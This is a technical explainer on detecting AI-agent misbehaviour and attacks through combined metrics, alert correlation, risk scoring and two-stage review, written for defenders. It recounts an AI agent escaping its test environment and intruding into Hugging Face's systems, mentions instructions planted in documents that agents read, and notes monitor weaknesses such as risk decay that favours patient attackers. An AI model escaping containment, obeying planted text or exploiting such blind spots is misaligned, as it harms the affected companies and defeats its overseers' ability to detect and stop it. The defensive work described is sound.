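If the three metrics are copies of one another, they always cross their limits together, so every rule has a 1% false-positive rate and a 60% detection rate. Real metrics fall somewhere between identical and independent. Suppose half of each metric's false alarms come from outages that push all three metrics over their limits. The vote can't remove those, so its false-positive rate is at least 0.5%, or more than 500 false alerts a day instead of the 30 expected from independent metrics.

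Voting also ignores how far a metric is above its limit. A session that sends out a thousand times the usual amount of data goes unflagged if nothing else about it is unusual. The company can avoid this by adding a second, much higher limit at which one metric is enough to raise an alert.

### Merging p-values

Unlike votes, p-values keep information about the size of each deviation. Several methods merge them into a single p-value:

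- **Fisher's method** adds up −2 ln p for all k metrics and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom (the number of squared z-scores in the sum).
- **Stouffer's method** converts each p-value to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by √k. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), it first appeared in a footnote to a 1949 study of soldiers.
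- **Brown's correction** adjusts Fisher's method for correlated metrics. If V is the variance of Fisher's total in normal operation, it divides the total by V/(4k) and uses 8k²/V degrees of freedom.
- **The Cauchy combination** calculates T, the average of tan((0.5 − p) × π), and gives a merged p-value of 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

The table shows their results when all three metrics are slightly unusual, and when one is very unusual and the other two are ordinary. Brown's correction here assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the metrics.

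| Method | p = 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | p = 0.0001, 0.5, 0.5 | Dependence it tolerates | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.006 | 0.002 | None | Either, with some preference for one large deviation |
| Stouffer | 0.002 | 0.016 | None, unless the divisor includes the correlations | Several small deviations |
| Brown | 0.027 | 0.013 | Correlations that the company has estimated | Similar to Fisher |
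| Cauchy | 0.05 | 0.0003 | Most kinds, if the merged p-value is small | One large deviation |

If the three p-values of 0.05 come from copies of one metric, the correct combined p-value is 0.05. Fisher's method gives a p-value about 8 times too small, and Stouffer's gives one about 23 times too small. The Cauchy combination gives exactly 0.05, as does Brown's correction with the right variance. But if the metrics are independent, the Cauchy combination still gives 0.05, so it adds no weight for three metrics being unusual at once.

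The Cauchy combination tolerates dependence because it turns small p-values into very large numbers. A p-value of 0.0001 becomes about 3,183, which dominates the average whatever the other metrics' values. *Cauchy combination test* (Liu and Xie, 2018) proves that the merged p-value becomes accurate as it gets smaller, whatever the correlations, if each pair of underlying z-scores follows a joint normal distribution. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to six other families of dependence.

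Its weakness is that it turns p-values close to 1 into very large negative numbers. If the company tests only for increases, an agent with far fewer errors than usual could have a p-value of 0.9999 for errors, which would cancel a p-value of 0.0001 for data sent out. Stouffer's method has the same problem. Two-sided p-values make this cancellation much less likely, because an unusually low reading then also has a small p-value.

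*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) shows that each common method is the most powerful test in some setting, so no method is best for every attack. Fisher's method is a reasonable default when the company doesn't know whether to expect one large deviation or several small ones.

Dependence matters less if the company has plenty of harmless sessions. It can calculate Fisher's total for each of them and use a quantile of these totals as the threshold. The false-positive rate will then be close to its target however the metrics are related. Correlated metrics can still put the wrong sessions at the top of the ranking, because the total counts the same evidence several times.

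### Adding up log-likelihood ratios

P-values describe only how rare a reading is in harmless sessions. A likelihood ratio also uses how common it is in harmful ones. If the signals are independent within each group, the company can multiply their ratios or, equivalently, add their logarithms. These figures are invented:

| Signal | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
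| New outside destination | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 4.1 |
| At least one access denial | 20% | 2% | 10 | 2.3 |
| Unusually large amount sent out | 40% | 5% | 8 | 2.1 |

A session with all three signals scores 8.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 4,800. Multiplying the company's starting odds of harm (1 to 9,999) by this ratio gives odds of about 0.48 to 1, a probability of 32%. Absent signals lower the score slightly. For example, the absence of a new destination subtracts 0.35.

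The calculated probability is wrong if the signals depend on each other. Suppose nearly every session with a new destination, harmful or harmless, also sends out an unusually large amount of data. The third signal then adds almost nothing to the first, and the correct probability is about 6%. The company could treat the two as one signal and measure how often they occur together.

This method gives higher scores to sessions that deviate in the way harmful sessions do, whether that is one large deviation or several small ones. According to a theorem by Neyman and Pearson, no other test catches more harmful sessions at the same false-positive rate if the probabilities are correct. *Combine and Conquer* (2024), a paper on merging detectors of unusual inputs, points out that the best test cannot be built without knowing the distribution of the anomalies. The company could estimate the ratios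 from planted attacks, but the estimates would depend on which attacks its testers chose.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

Twenty metrics form 190 pairs, and the company has to estimate a correlation for each pair. Even with perfectly normal data, too few readings can cause many false alarms. The table shows the average false-alarm rate for a chi-squared limit meant to give 0.27%. Four weeks of hourly readings provide 20 readings for a single weekday hour and 672 in total.

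| Metrics | 20 baseline readings | 672 baseline readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 32% | 0.4% |

If there are fewer readings than metrics, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. A limit based on the F distribution accounts for uncertainty in the estimates and corrects the average false-alarm rate. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) instead sets the limit at a quantile of T-squared on a second batch of normal data, which requires no theoretical distribution.

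A small error in a high correlation can cause many more false alarms. If the company assumes a correlation of 0.9 between calls and tokens when the true value is 0.8, its false-alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 2.2%. Such an error could easily arise when an agent gets a new type of task that needs more or fewer tokens per call.

**Shrinkage** guards against correlations that look strong only by chance. It replaces the estimated matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simpler one, such as one with no correlations. Giving the simpler matrix a weight of 20% reduces a correlation of 0.9 to 0.72. The squared distance for the hour with many calls and few tokens then falls from 80 to 29, which is still well above the limit. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the weight from the data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026)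 uses this method to merge anomaly scores from a model's layers.

Even with shrinkage, the Mahalanobis distance isn't always the best choice. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compared it with two distances that ignore correlations, using features of language models' internal activity. The Mahalanobis distance did worse on all but one of the larger models, even though the researchers had stabilised its matrix and reported its best setting.

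Bad data in the baseline can hide an attack by changing the correlations. Suppose 10% of the baseline hours had call counts two standard deviations above normal and token counts two standard deviations below. The squared distance for such an hour would be 8 instead of 80, which is below the limit. Medians of the separate metrics wouldn't solve this, because they don't measure how metrics move together. The minimum covariance determinant method is more suitable. It looks for the most tightly grouped subset of the readings, often half or three quarters of them, and estimates the averages and covariances from that subset.

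### Irrelevant metrics dilute the signal

Each extra metric adds random variation to the distance, so the limit has to rise to keep the false-alarm rate the same. Suppose an attack raises one metric by four standard deviations. With only that metric, a three-sigma limit detects the attack in 84% of readings. Adding nine independent metrics that the attack doesn't affect reduces the detection rate to about 42%, and adding nineteen reduces it to about 26%.

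A metric that doesn't change during an attack can still help detect it if it normally moves with one that does. If the agent's calls rise by two standard deviations while its tokens stay exactly average, the squared distance is 4/0.19 = 21, well above the limit of 11.8, because average token use normally comes with an average number of calls. An unrelated metric, such as the number of installed tools, would mostly add noise.

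The company can reduce dilution by grouping related metrics before combining them, for example into one score each for volume, errors and destinations. It could also drop metrics that planted attacks never change, but it should test the shorter list on new attacks in case it has dropped the only metric that would reveal an unfamiliar attack.

### Finding the metrics behind an alert

A reviewer can't tell what happened from a squared distance of 80 alone. If the metrics are uncorrelated, the squared distance is the sum of their squared z-scores, so the reviewer can see how much each metric contributed. If the metrics are correlated, the company can split the squared distance in steps, first measuring how unusual one metric is alone and then how unusual the next one is given the first.

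In the hour with 240 calls and 300,000 tokens, the calls alone contribute 2² = 4. An hour with 240 calls normally uses about 490,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 22,000. The actual 300,000 is 8.7 standard deviations below that, which contributes the other 76. A useful alert would show the reviewer the expected and actual numbers of tokens.

The order of the metrics affects how the distance is split between them. If the split started with tokens, the alert would list 164 expected calls and 240 actual calls. Both orders give a correct description, but the distance can't show whether the agent made too many calls or used too few tokens. Likelihood ratios are easier to explain because each signal has its own term in the sum. If the company merges p-values, it can list the smallest ones.

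Knowing which metrics changed doesn't necessarily reveal the cause. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The monitor detected many failing runs, but its signals were little better than chance at identifying which failures a better plan would fix.

### Tests on agent data

Few studies have compared a combined score with the best single metric on real agent runs, and most of those comparisons were about detecting failed tasks rather than attacks. In the most detailed comparison, by Kumar and colleagues, an agent attempted 361 tasks and failed 71. The table shows how well different sets of metrics separated failed runs from successful ones after the runs had ended.

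| Metrics | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total tokens | 0.802 |
| Eight metrics, including tokens, run length and phrases such as "not working" | 0.828 |
| Twelve metrics, without run length or tokens | 0.808 |
| All fourteen metrics | 0.811 |

The gain from combining eight metrics could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and adding six more made the result significantly worse. In a stricter test that repeated the metric selection for each part of the data, the combination scored 0.802, the same as tokens alone.

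Combining helped more when the monitor had to raise an alarm during the run. At each step, the monitor added six z-scores, with signs fixed in advance, and fed the sum into a CUSUM. The next table shows the share of failures detected at different limits on false alarms among successful runs.

| False-alarm limit | Six metrics combined | Tokens only | Number of steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
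| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

At the 10% limit, the combination and tokens alone differed by only about five of the 71 failures. At the strictest limit tested, tokens alone did slightly better, and the company's own limit of 0.04% is more than a hundred times stricter than that. The combination detected none of the failures in tasks with documents or a media player, because those runs tended to end quickly without looking unusual.

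Naagarajan and Streif added up three signals with equal weights: the model's internal activity, tool errors and the text of the run. The sum had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.787 for internal activity alone. But the 0.813 probably comes from an earlier set of runs, the only set with data on tool errors, where the text alone scored 0.805. If so, the other two signals added almost nothing. In an easier version of the test, using labelled failures to choose the weights raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862, so equal weights seem a sensible start.

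A second type of metric doesn't always add information. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) combined measures of how an agent interacts with websites with measures of how consistently it decides when given the same choice several times. The interaction measures were the stronger of the two when used alone. The consistency measures added information on only one of two benchmarks, and they require extra computation because the model has to generate several answers.

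The most favourable results come from artificial data. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, groups about 15 metrics into five scores, then applies both an adaptive limit to each score and a Mahalanobis distance to all five. These are his results for agents that drift from their goals in simulated workflows:

| Method | False-positive rate | Average time to detection |
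|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit for each metric | 4.5% | 12.3 seconds |
| Adaptive limit for each score | 2.8% | 9.8 seconds |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.1% | 10.1 seconds |
| Adaptive limits and Mahalanobis distance | 0.9% | 5.6 seconds |

The lower false alarm rate in the last row is hard to explain. If an alarm from either test counts, running both should give at least as many false alarms as running either one alone with the same limits. The lower rate would make sense only if the limits were stricter or some alarms didn't count.

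*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) tested an index of six signals for detecting overloaded agents. The full index detected 97 of 100 artificial overloads, while queue length alone and tool errors alone each missed most types of overload. For overloads that affected only tool errors, removing that signal from the index cut detection from 85% to zero. But the researchers designed each type of overload to raise one particular signal, so the test was almost certain to favour the full index.

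There is even less evidence about attacks. Zavrak's classifier caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, 82% of those that changed only results, and a much smaller share of those that changed only arguments. This suggests that changes in two places are easier to detect, though the second change adds little when the first is already obvious. These results don't show how well a score combined from separate metrics would work. To find out, the company could compare its combined score with each single metric on the same planted attacks, using thresholds that give the same false-positive rate.

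## Grouping alerts into incidents

A combined score uses metrics from one agent at one time. The signs of an attack are often spread over several hours and several logs, and each detector raises its own alert. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert correlation as the automated grouping of alerts that are related in time and meaning into a possible incident. Correlation can turn hundreds of alerts into one and reveal an attack that no single alert would show.

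### What links two alerts

The strongest link between alerts is usually a shared identity, such as the same agent, user, credential, machine or parent process (the program that started another program). A tool log may record the agent, while a login log records the key it used and a network log records only the machine, so the company needs a table of which keys and machines belong to which agents. The detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses tables like this, so an event on a device also counts towards the device's owner. The parent process matters most for agents that exist for only a few seconds. If one agent starts ten short-lived agents and each raises a single alert, the parent may be the only link between those alerts.

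Closeness in time alone is weak evidence, because in a large company something else unusual probably happened in the same hour. It is more useful as a limit on the other links. Two alerts about the same key probably belong together if they are ten minutes apart, but probably don't if they are a month apart. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) groups alerts by shared properties within time cutoffs, and reports that well-chosen cutoffs can produce groups that match a single step of an attack. It then uses a neural network to compare new groups with past incidents. The survey finds that networks of this type are the most thoroughly benchmarked correlation method, but are not yet ready for use everywhere.

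Many attacks also follow a rough order. In the survey's typical chain, the attacker sends a deceptive email, steals a password, gains wider access, then collects data and sends it out. Alerts that fit this order are more suspicious than the same alerts in reverse. But attackers skip steps and return to earlier ones, and clock differences between machines can make two alerts appear in the wrong order, so it's safer to treat order as extra evidence than to require it.

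Similar content can link alerts from agents that have nothing else in common. Suppose the attacker who planted text in invoice 4471 put the same sentence in thirty other invoices, and a few of the agents that read them triggered alerts. The sentence would connect those alerts even if the agents used different keys and machines. A simple measure of similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The company should remove the alerts' standard wording before comparing them, or every "new outside destination" alert will resemble all the others.

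### Five alerts from three logs

In this invented example, an attacker takes over a customer service agent named support-12. Each alert has low severity.

| Time | Log | Alert | Identity in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Tool calls | First read of the full customer table | Agent support-12 |
| 10:10 | Tool calls | Five access denials in ten minutes | Agent support-12 |
| 10:30 | Logins | Key used from a new machine | Key K7, machine M3 |
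| 10:50 | Tool calls | Unusually large compressed file | Key K7 |
| 11:00 | Network | First contact with an outside server | Machine M3 |

No single identity appears in all five rows. The first two alerts name the agent. The company's table lists K7 as that agent's key, which adds the third and fourth alerts to the group. The login at 10:30 connects K7 to machine M3, which adds the fifth.

Each alert has a plausible harmless explanation. The agent could have a new type of request, an expired permission, a new server, a monthly report to compress or a new supplier to contact. All five are much less likely to have happened to the same agent within an hour, in the order a thief would follow.

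The incident should show the reviewer how its alerts are linked, because some links may be wrong. For example, if forty other agents also use M3, the outside server may be unrelated to support-12.

### Risk scores that build up and fade

The company can also keep a running risk score for each agent or user instead of looking for particular combinations of alerts. In the simplest version, each alert adds points, and the company opens an incident when the total passes a threshold. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks spread over a conversation, gives the example of risk-based alerting from the software company Splunk, which adds up the points for each anomaly rather than averaging them. Five alerts worth 20 points each add up to 100, but their average is 20, the same as for a single alert.

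*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses a formula that keeps the risk between 0 and 1:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

The weight w of an alert depends on its score s and on f, the number of times a day that its rule goes off:

w = s/(1 + log(1 + f))

Frequent alerts therefore count for less. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens. The detector alerts a reviewer when the risk reaches 0.7 and either at least two different signals contributed or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5. It then sends no more alerts about that agent for six hours.

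The next table applies these rules to support-12, with natural logarithms and a score of 0.6 for every alert.

| Time | Alert | Alerts of this kind a day | Weight | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Customer table | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10:10 | Access denials | 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10:30 | New machine | 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 10:50 | Large file | 4 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 11:00 | Outside server | 41 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

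The fifth alert raises the risk above the threshold. It adds little to the risk because new destinations cause about 41 false alerts a day at this company, but the earlier alerts had already brought it close to 0.7.

Fading keeps old, harmless alerts from adding up forever, but it also helps a patient attacker. If the same five alerts came 12 hours apart, the risk would never rise above 0.40. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) collects rules from the literature that limit an entity's total risk over 24 hours, 7 days or 30 days. A company could use a short and a long period together, with a higher threshold for the long one.

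The score can also reach zero at a fixed time. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) describes this for warning signs such as the address of a malicious server. In one example, a score of 80 halves after 48 hours and reaches zero after a week. A fixed end makes it clear when an alert no longer belongs to an incident, whereas a score that keeps halving never reaches zero.

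Some companies also multiply the risk for important users or machines, such as by doubling it for payroll agents. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* leaves these multipliers out of its evaluation because choosing them is largely subjective and because researchers who know which machines were attacked could unintentionally give them higher multipliers. A company that tunes its multipliers on attacks it planted itself has the same problem.

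### When one event counts several times

Suppose an agent uploads one large file to a new server. One detector flags the destination, another the amount of data and a third the unusual sequence of calls. If each alert has a weight of 0.35, the risk rises to 1 − 0.65³ = 0.73, which is enough for this one upload to open an incident. Requiring two different signals doesn't prevent this, because the three detectors are different. The formula treats their alerts as independent evidence, although all three come from the same event.

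The company can fix this by giving each event an identifier and counting only the highest weight among its alerts, which is 0.35 here. *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) similarly merges three components' alerts about each network flow into one severity level, and a separate module looks for patterns across times and machines.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also includes a variant that takes the maximum risk instead of accumulating it. Taking the maximum over everything an agent does would remove the double counting but would also give support-12 a risk of only 0.35. Taking the maximum within each event and then accumulating across events makes more sense.

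Another rule in the risk-based alerting literature triggers on risk from several types of source. This is a better safeguard than counting detectors, but one upload can still count as two sources if it appears in both the tool log and the network log.

A single event can also raise the risk of several entities. If an event on M3 counts towards both the machine and its owner, reviewers may get two incidents about the same upload. The company should merge incidents that share most of their alerts.

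### Groups that form by chance

Detectors that feed a grouping system usually have low thresholds, since no one reads their alerts individually. Suppose they produce 1,000 harmless alerts a day, or two for each of the 500 agents, at random times. The table shows how often several alerts for the same agent would fall in the same window by chance.

| Window | Groups of at least three alerts a day | Groups of at least five alerts a day |
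|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | 0.0004 |
| 6 hours | 29 | 0.3 |
| 24 hours | 162 | 26 |

With a 24-hour window, reviewing every group of three would take more than three times the company's daily capacity of 50 reviews. The table uses windows that don't overlap, and a sliding window would find more groups. Real alerts also cluster for harmless reasons such as outages, which would increase the number of groups further.

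If all the alerts in a group must come from the same agent, the number of chance groups grows in proportion to the number of agents. Grouping by time alone scales much worse. The roughly 42 alerts in an average hour form about 870 pairs, and doubling the number of agents would raise that to about 3,470.

The incident at support-12 depends on a chain of links from agent to key to machine, but accidental links can form chains too. If any two of the day's 1,000 alerts have a 0.1% chance of an accidental link, each alert has about one such link on average. Above that level, accidental links begin to join a large share of the alerts into one group. A server shared by all 500 agents could have that effect immediately, so the company should ignore identities that many agents share and limit the length of chains.

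Three different alerts can occur in six orders, so requiring one particular order removes about five in six of the groups that form by chance. However, the company also misses attacks that take the steps in another order.

The company can use its own alert history to estimate how many groups form by chance. It takes several weeks of alerts and shifts each detector's alerts by a different number of whole days, which keeps each alert's time of day but breaks most real connections between detectors. If the original data contain 30 groups a day and the shifted data contain 29, the grouping rule is finding almost no groups beyond those expected by chance.

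### Changes spread across the fleet

Some changes are too small to raise even a low-severity alert for any one agent. Suppose an attacker puts an instruction in a document that all 500 agents read, and each agent's hourly calls rise by 0.3 standard deviations, which is six extra calls for the 200-call agent. Averaging across agents reduces random variation, just as adding up one agent's metrics does. If the agents vary independently, the fleet's average z-score rises by 6.7 of its own standard deviations.

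A correlation of just 0.01 between agents, for example because they share customers and databases, would reduce this to 2.7. A single agent can also distort the average. An agent stuck in a loop and making 3,200 calls an hour has a z-score of 150 and raises the fleet's average by 0.3, even if the others don't change.

Counting the unusually busy agents avoids this distortion. If the data follow a bell curve, about 79 of 500 agents are normally more than one standard deviation above their own averages. The attack would raise that count to about 121, while the looping agent could add only one.

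A shared software update can produce the same pattern. For example, a new version of a tool might make an extra call to check each result. The company should compare when the change began with its release records, and check whether agents without the update changed too.

Giving each update to a randomly chosen half of the agents first can make this comparison much stronger. The difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a rise of 0.3 in the updated half is 3.4 standard deviations. A busy hour affects both halves and mostly cancels out. But even a clear match with an update doesn't prove that the change is harmless, because an attacker may have tampered with the update. Someone still needs to check that the developers intended the extra calls.

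Totals can also reveal a problem when each event looks routine on its own. OpenNMS (2026), which makes network monitoring software, gives the example of 181 new devices that appeared on the AI company Hugging Face's network during an intrusion in July 2026. One new device is normal, but that many in a few days should raise an alarm. OpenNMS had no part in the incident and has an interest in selling such alarms, but the idea could be applied to new agents, keys or destinations at little cost.

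### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Like the company with 500 agents, Hugging Face had to connect many weak signals, but it had to find someone else's agent in its logs rather than a change in one of its own.

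Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the company's anomaly-detection pipeline with finding the intrusion. The pipeline uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the correlation between those signals flagged the compromise. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the company detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it.

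Rob T. Lee of the security training organisation SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, describes the early probing as low-confidence events that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Accumulated risk scores are meant for this situation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's later account, which describes having to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems". The agent kept trying new routes, and its thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

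That later account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is a technical timeline published on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of reconstructed actions for each day:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
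| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

About two thirds of the actions happened at the weekend, when fewer people are likely to be watching. Hugging Face's systems could not have detected all the actions. According to the timeline's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed them from the agent's own logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine while stopping the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, estimates that the agent spent only about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

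Hatagale interprets the timeline as showing that the security software combined its signals into a coherent picture of an attack but didn't raise the alert's severity or page the on-call staff, which delayed the response. noze agrees that the severity stayed too low but says the signals weren't correlated while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure supports Hatagale on correlation, which it credits with the detection. Neither article gives the length of the delay, so it isn't clear how much of the intrusion paging staff promptly would have prevented.

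*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) distinguishes correlation, which means grouping alerts that belong together, from prioritisation, which means choosing the incident people should look at first. If Hatagale is right, Hugging Face's system succeeded at correlation but failed at prioritisation.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should help with weekend attacks, but only if the system rates the incident as high severity. If an incident takes the highest severity among its alerts, the five low-severity alerts about support-12 become a low-severity incident and the system pages nobody. The severity should depend on the accumulated risk instead. The company can test the whole chain by planting a group of weak alerts on a Saturday night and timing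 how long a person takes to respond.

A page still depends on someone acting quickly. AWS recommends containing the agent automatically above a set severity, by saving its memory and open sessions and then revoking its credentials. Like any automatic stop, containment needs a higher threshold than a page. AWS also recommends collecting findings from its different security services in one place so that investigators can compare them.

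The case shows that correlated signals can expose an attack by an AI agent, but the evidence comes from the company that was attacked, and noze notes that no outside investigator has confirmed the account. The published accounts also omit how many harmless events the pipeline flagged, so its precision is unknown.

Hatagale suggests that other companies measure their own systems by replaying the recorded attack in a test environment and counting the actions before the first alert. They can then check whether the same detector also goes off during legitimate work. Counting actions is useful because an agent can take so many in an hour. Only 56 of the roughly 17,600 actions, or 0.3%, sent data out, so a detector that responds only to that step would have very few chances to catch the attack.

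## Reviewing what the detector flags

A detector that uses little compute can score all 100,000 of the company's daily sessions, but people can read only a tiny share of them. A language model, a person or both therefore usually review the sessions the detector flags in a second stage.

### How two stages multiply

Suppose the first stage flags 1% of harmless sessions and 90% of harmful ones. The second stage reviews only the flagged sessions, and passes on 5% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones.

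| | Harmless sessions a day | Harmful sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 99,990 | 10 |
| After the first stage | 1,000 | 9 |
| After the second stage | 50 | 8.1 |

Together the stages catch 81% of harmful sessions. About one alert in seven flags a session that is actually harmful, compared with one in 112 after the first stage alone.

A second stage also lets the first use a lower threshold. On its own, the bell-curve detector described earlier catches only 43% of harmful sessions if it has to keep false alerts to 40 a day. If it flags 1% of harmless sessions, it catches 80% of harmful ones. After this second stage, 72% would still be caught, with 50 false alerts a day.

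But the second stage covers only the traces that the first stage flags. A reviewer who compared the trace for invoice 4471 with the original request would probably notice the wrong supplier's contract. If the first stage uses only metrics, that trace never reaches the reviewer.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates assumes that the stages err independently, so that the second stage is as accurate on flagged sessions as on any others. This is doubtful, because the harmless sessions that reach it are the strangest 1%. If it flagged 30% of them instead of 5%, the company would get 300 false alerts a day. The company can avoid the assumption by measuring the second stage only on sessions that the first has flagged.

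Shared blind spots can help the two stages catch harmful sessions, but they make the second stage less useful as a check on the first. If both stages miss the same 10% of harmful sessions, together they catch 90%, compared with 81% if their errors are independent, because the second stage loses nothing more. But suppose the company has the second stage read unflagged sessions to look for attacks that the first stage missed. It would find 90% of them if the errors were independent but none if the blind spots were identical, and the company might wrongly conclude that the first stage had missed no attacks.

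Language models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. For the leading models, however, Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between companies as within one. Pairing a leading model with a small, less accurate one reduced the overlap much more than pairing it with a leading model from another company.

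In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two-stage grading of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The first stage was a decision model, a cheap classifier that gives probabilities without written reasoning. On its most confident errors, language models gave the same wrong answer more than 85% of the time, compared with about half if errors were independent. Passing its uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, so the main benefit was lower cost.

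None of these tests involved monitoring agents. A detector that reads metrics and a model that reads text probably have less in common than two language models do, but their errors may still be correlated.

### A cheap first stage on agent traces

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured how many attacks are missed because of first-stage filtering. Their first stage uses rules instead of statistics to select risky actions, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. A language model then examines each selected action before the agent carries it out. They tested this on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

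| What the language model reads | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

With the tuned rules, the system used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but missed ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the trace recorded only as element numbers, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model read the relevant actions but underrated their severity.

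Zhang and colleagues also counted a trace as detected when the model's provider blocked the audit request, apparently because the trace contained harmful material. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 rested only on such a refusal. A company should likewise send a refused trace to a human reviewer, since treating it as harmless would discard some of the worst cases.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

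Google offers a two-stage detector, which was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models scan the logs for outliers, then a language model reads the flagged sessions and explains its verdict. A third layer can examine individual tool calls and their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a session in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it retrieves the whole catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations, but the system's first layer flags it because of the number of calls and their repetition. The second layer reads the exchange and identifies systematic scraping. The system reports a "Resource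 exhaustion" finding with Critical severity and a probability of 95%, and advises limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

The example shows why a second stage needs more than the trace. A warehouse manager checking stock could make the same calls, and the description doesn't include the user's job or whether they are allowed to see the whole catalogue. Without that information, the 95% figure is hard to justify. Neither source reports a false-positive rate or any test of whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

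The analysis runs outside the agent's process, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't stop the action it is analysing. An application can fetch the findings and block later calls if the severity and probability exceed its own thresholds. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic.

The service lists only agents that run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit and log their full prompts and responses in the United States. It doesn't analyse them until somebody turns analysis on. A company with no findings should first check which of its agents the service is analysing.

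### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026 the data company Snowflake described a detector that reads whole trajectories, meaning the ordered goals, decisions and actions in a session, rather than metrics. It looks mainly for people who use agents for hacking or other unauthorised work. Reviewers checked 610 flagged sessions from inside the company:

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
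|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case turned out to be real, precision would be only 8%. Most false alerts came from legitimate work that looked like an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Reviewers who read the full sequence of actions therefore still need to know who authorised them.

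Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in normal use, because the detector selected the sessions. The post omits the number of sessions scanned, so the false-positive rate and the number of missed cases are unknown.

A later version of Snowflake's post drops the 610 sessions and describes a two-stage system, with a small model for screening and a larger one that also sees the user's role and authorisation. In a test on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was real, because an agent had shut down a process for everyone in a shared workspace. In about 6,000 sessions of authorised attack testing, the system initially found risky activity by every participant but raised no alerts once it took their permission into account. That is a good result, as long as nobody can abuse such a permission.

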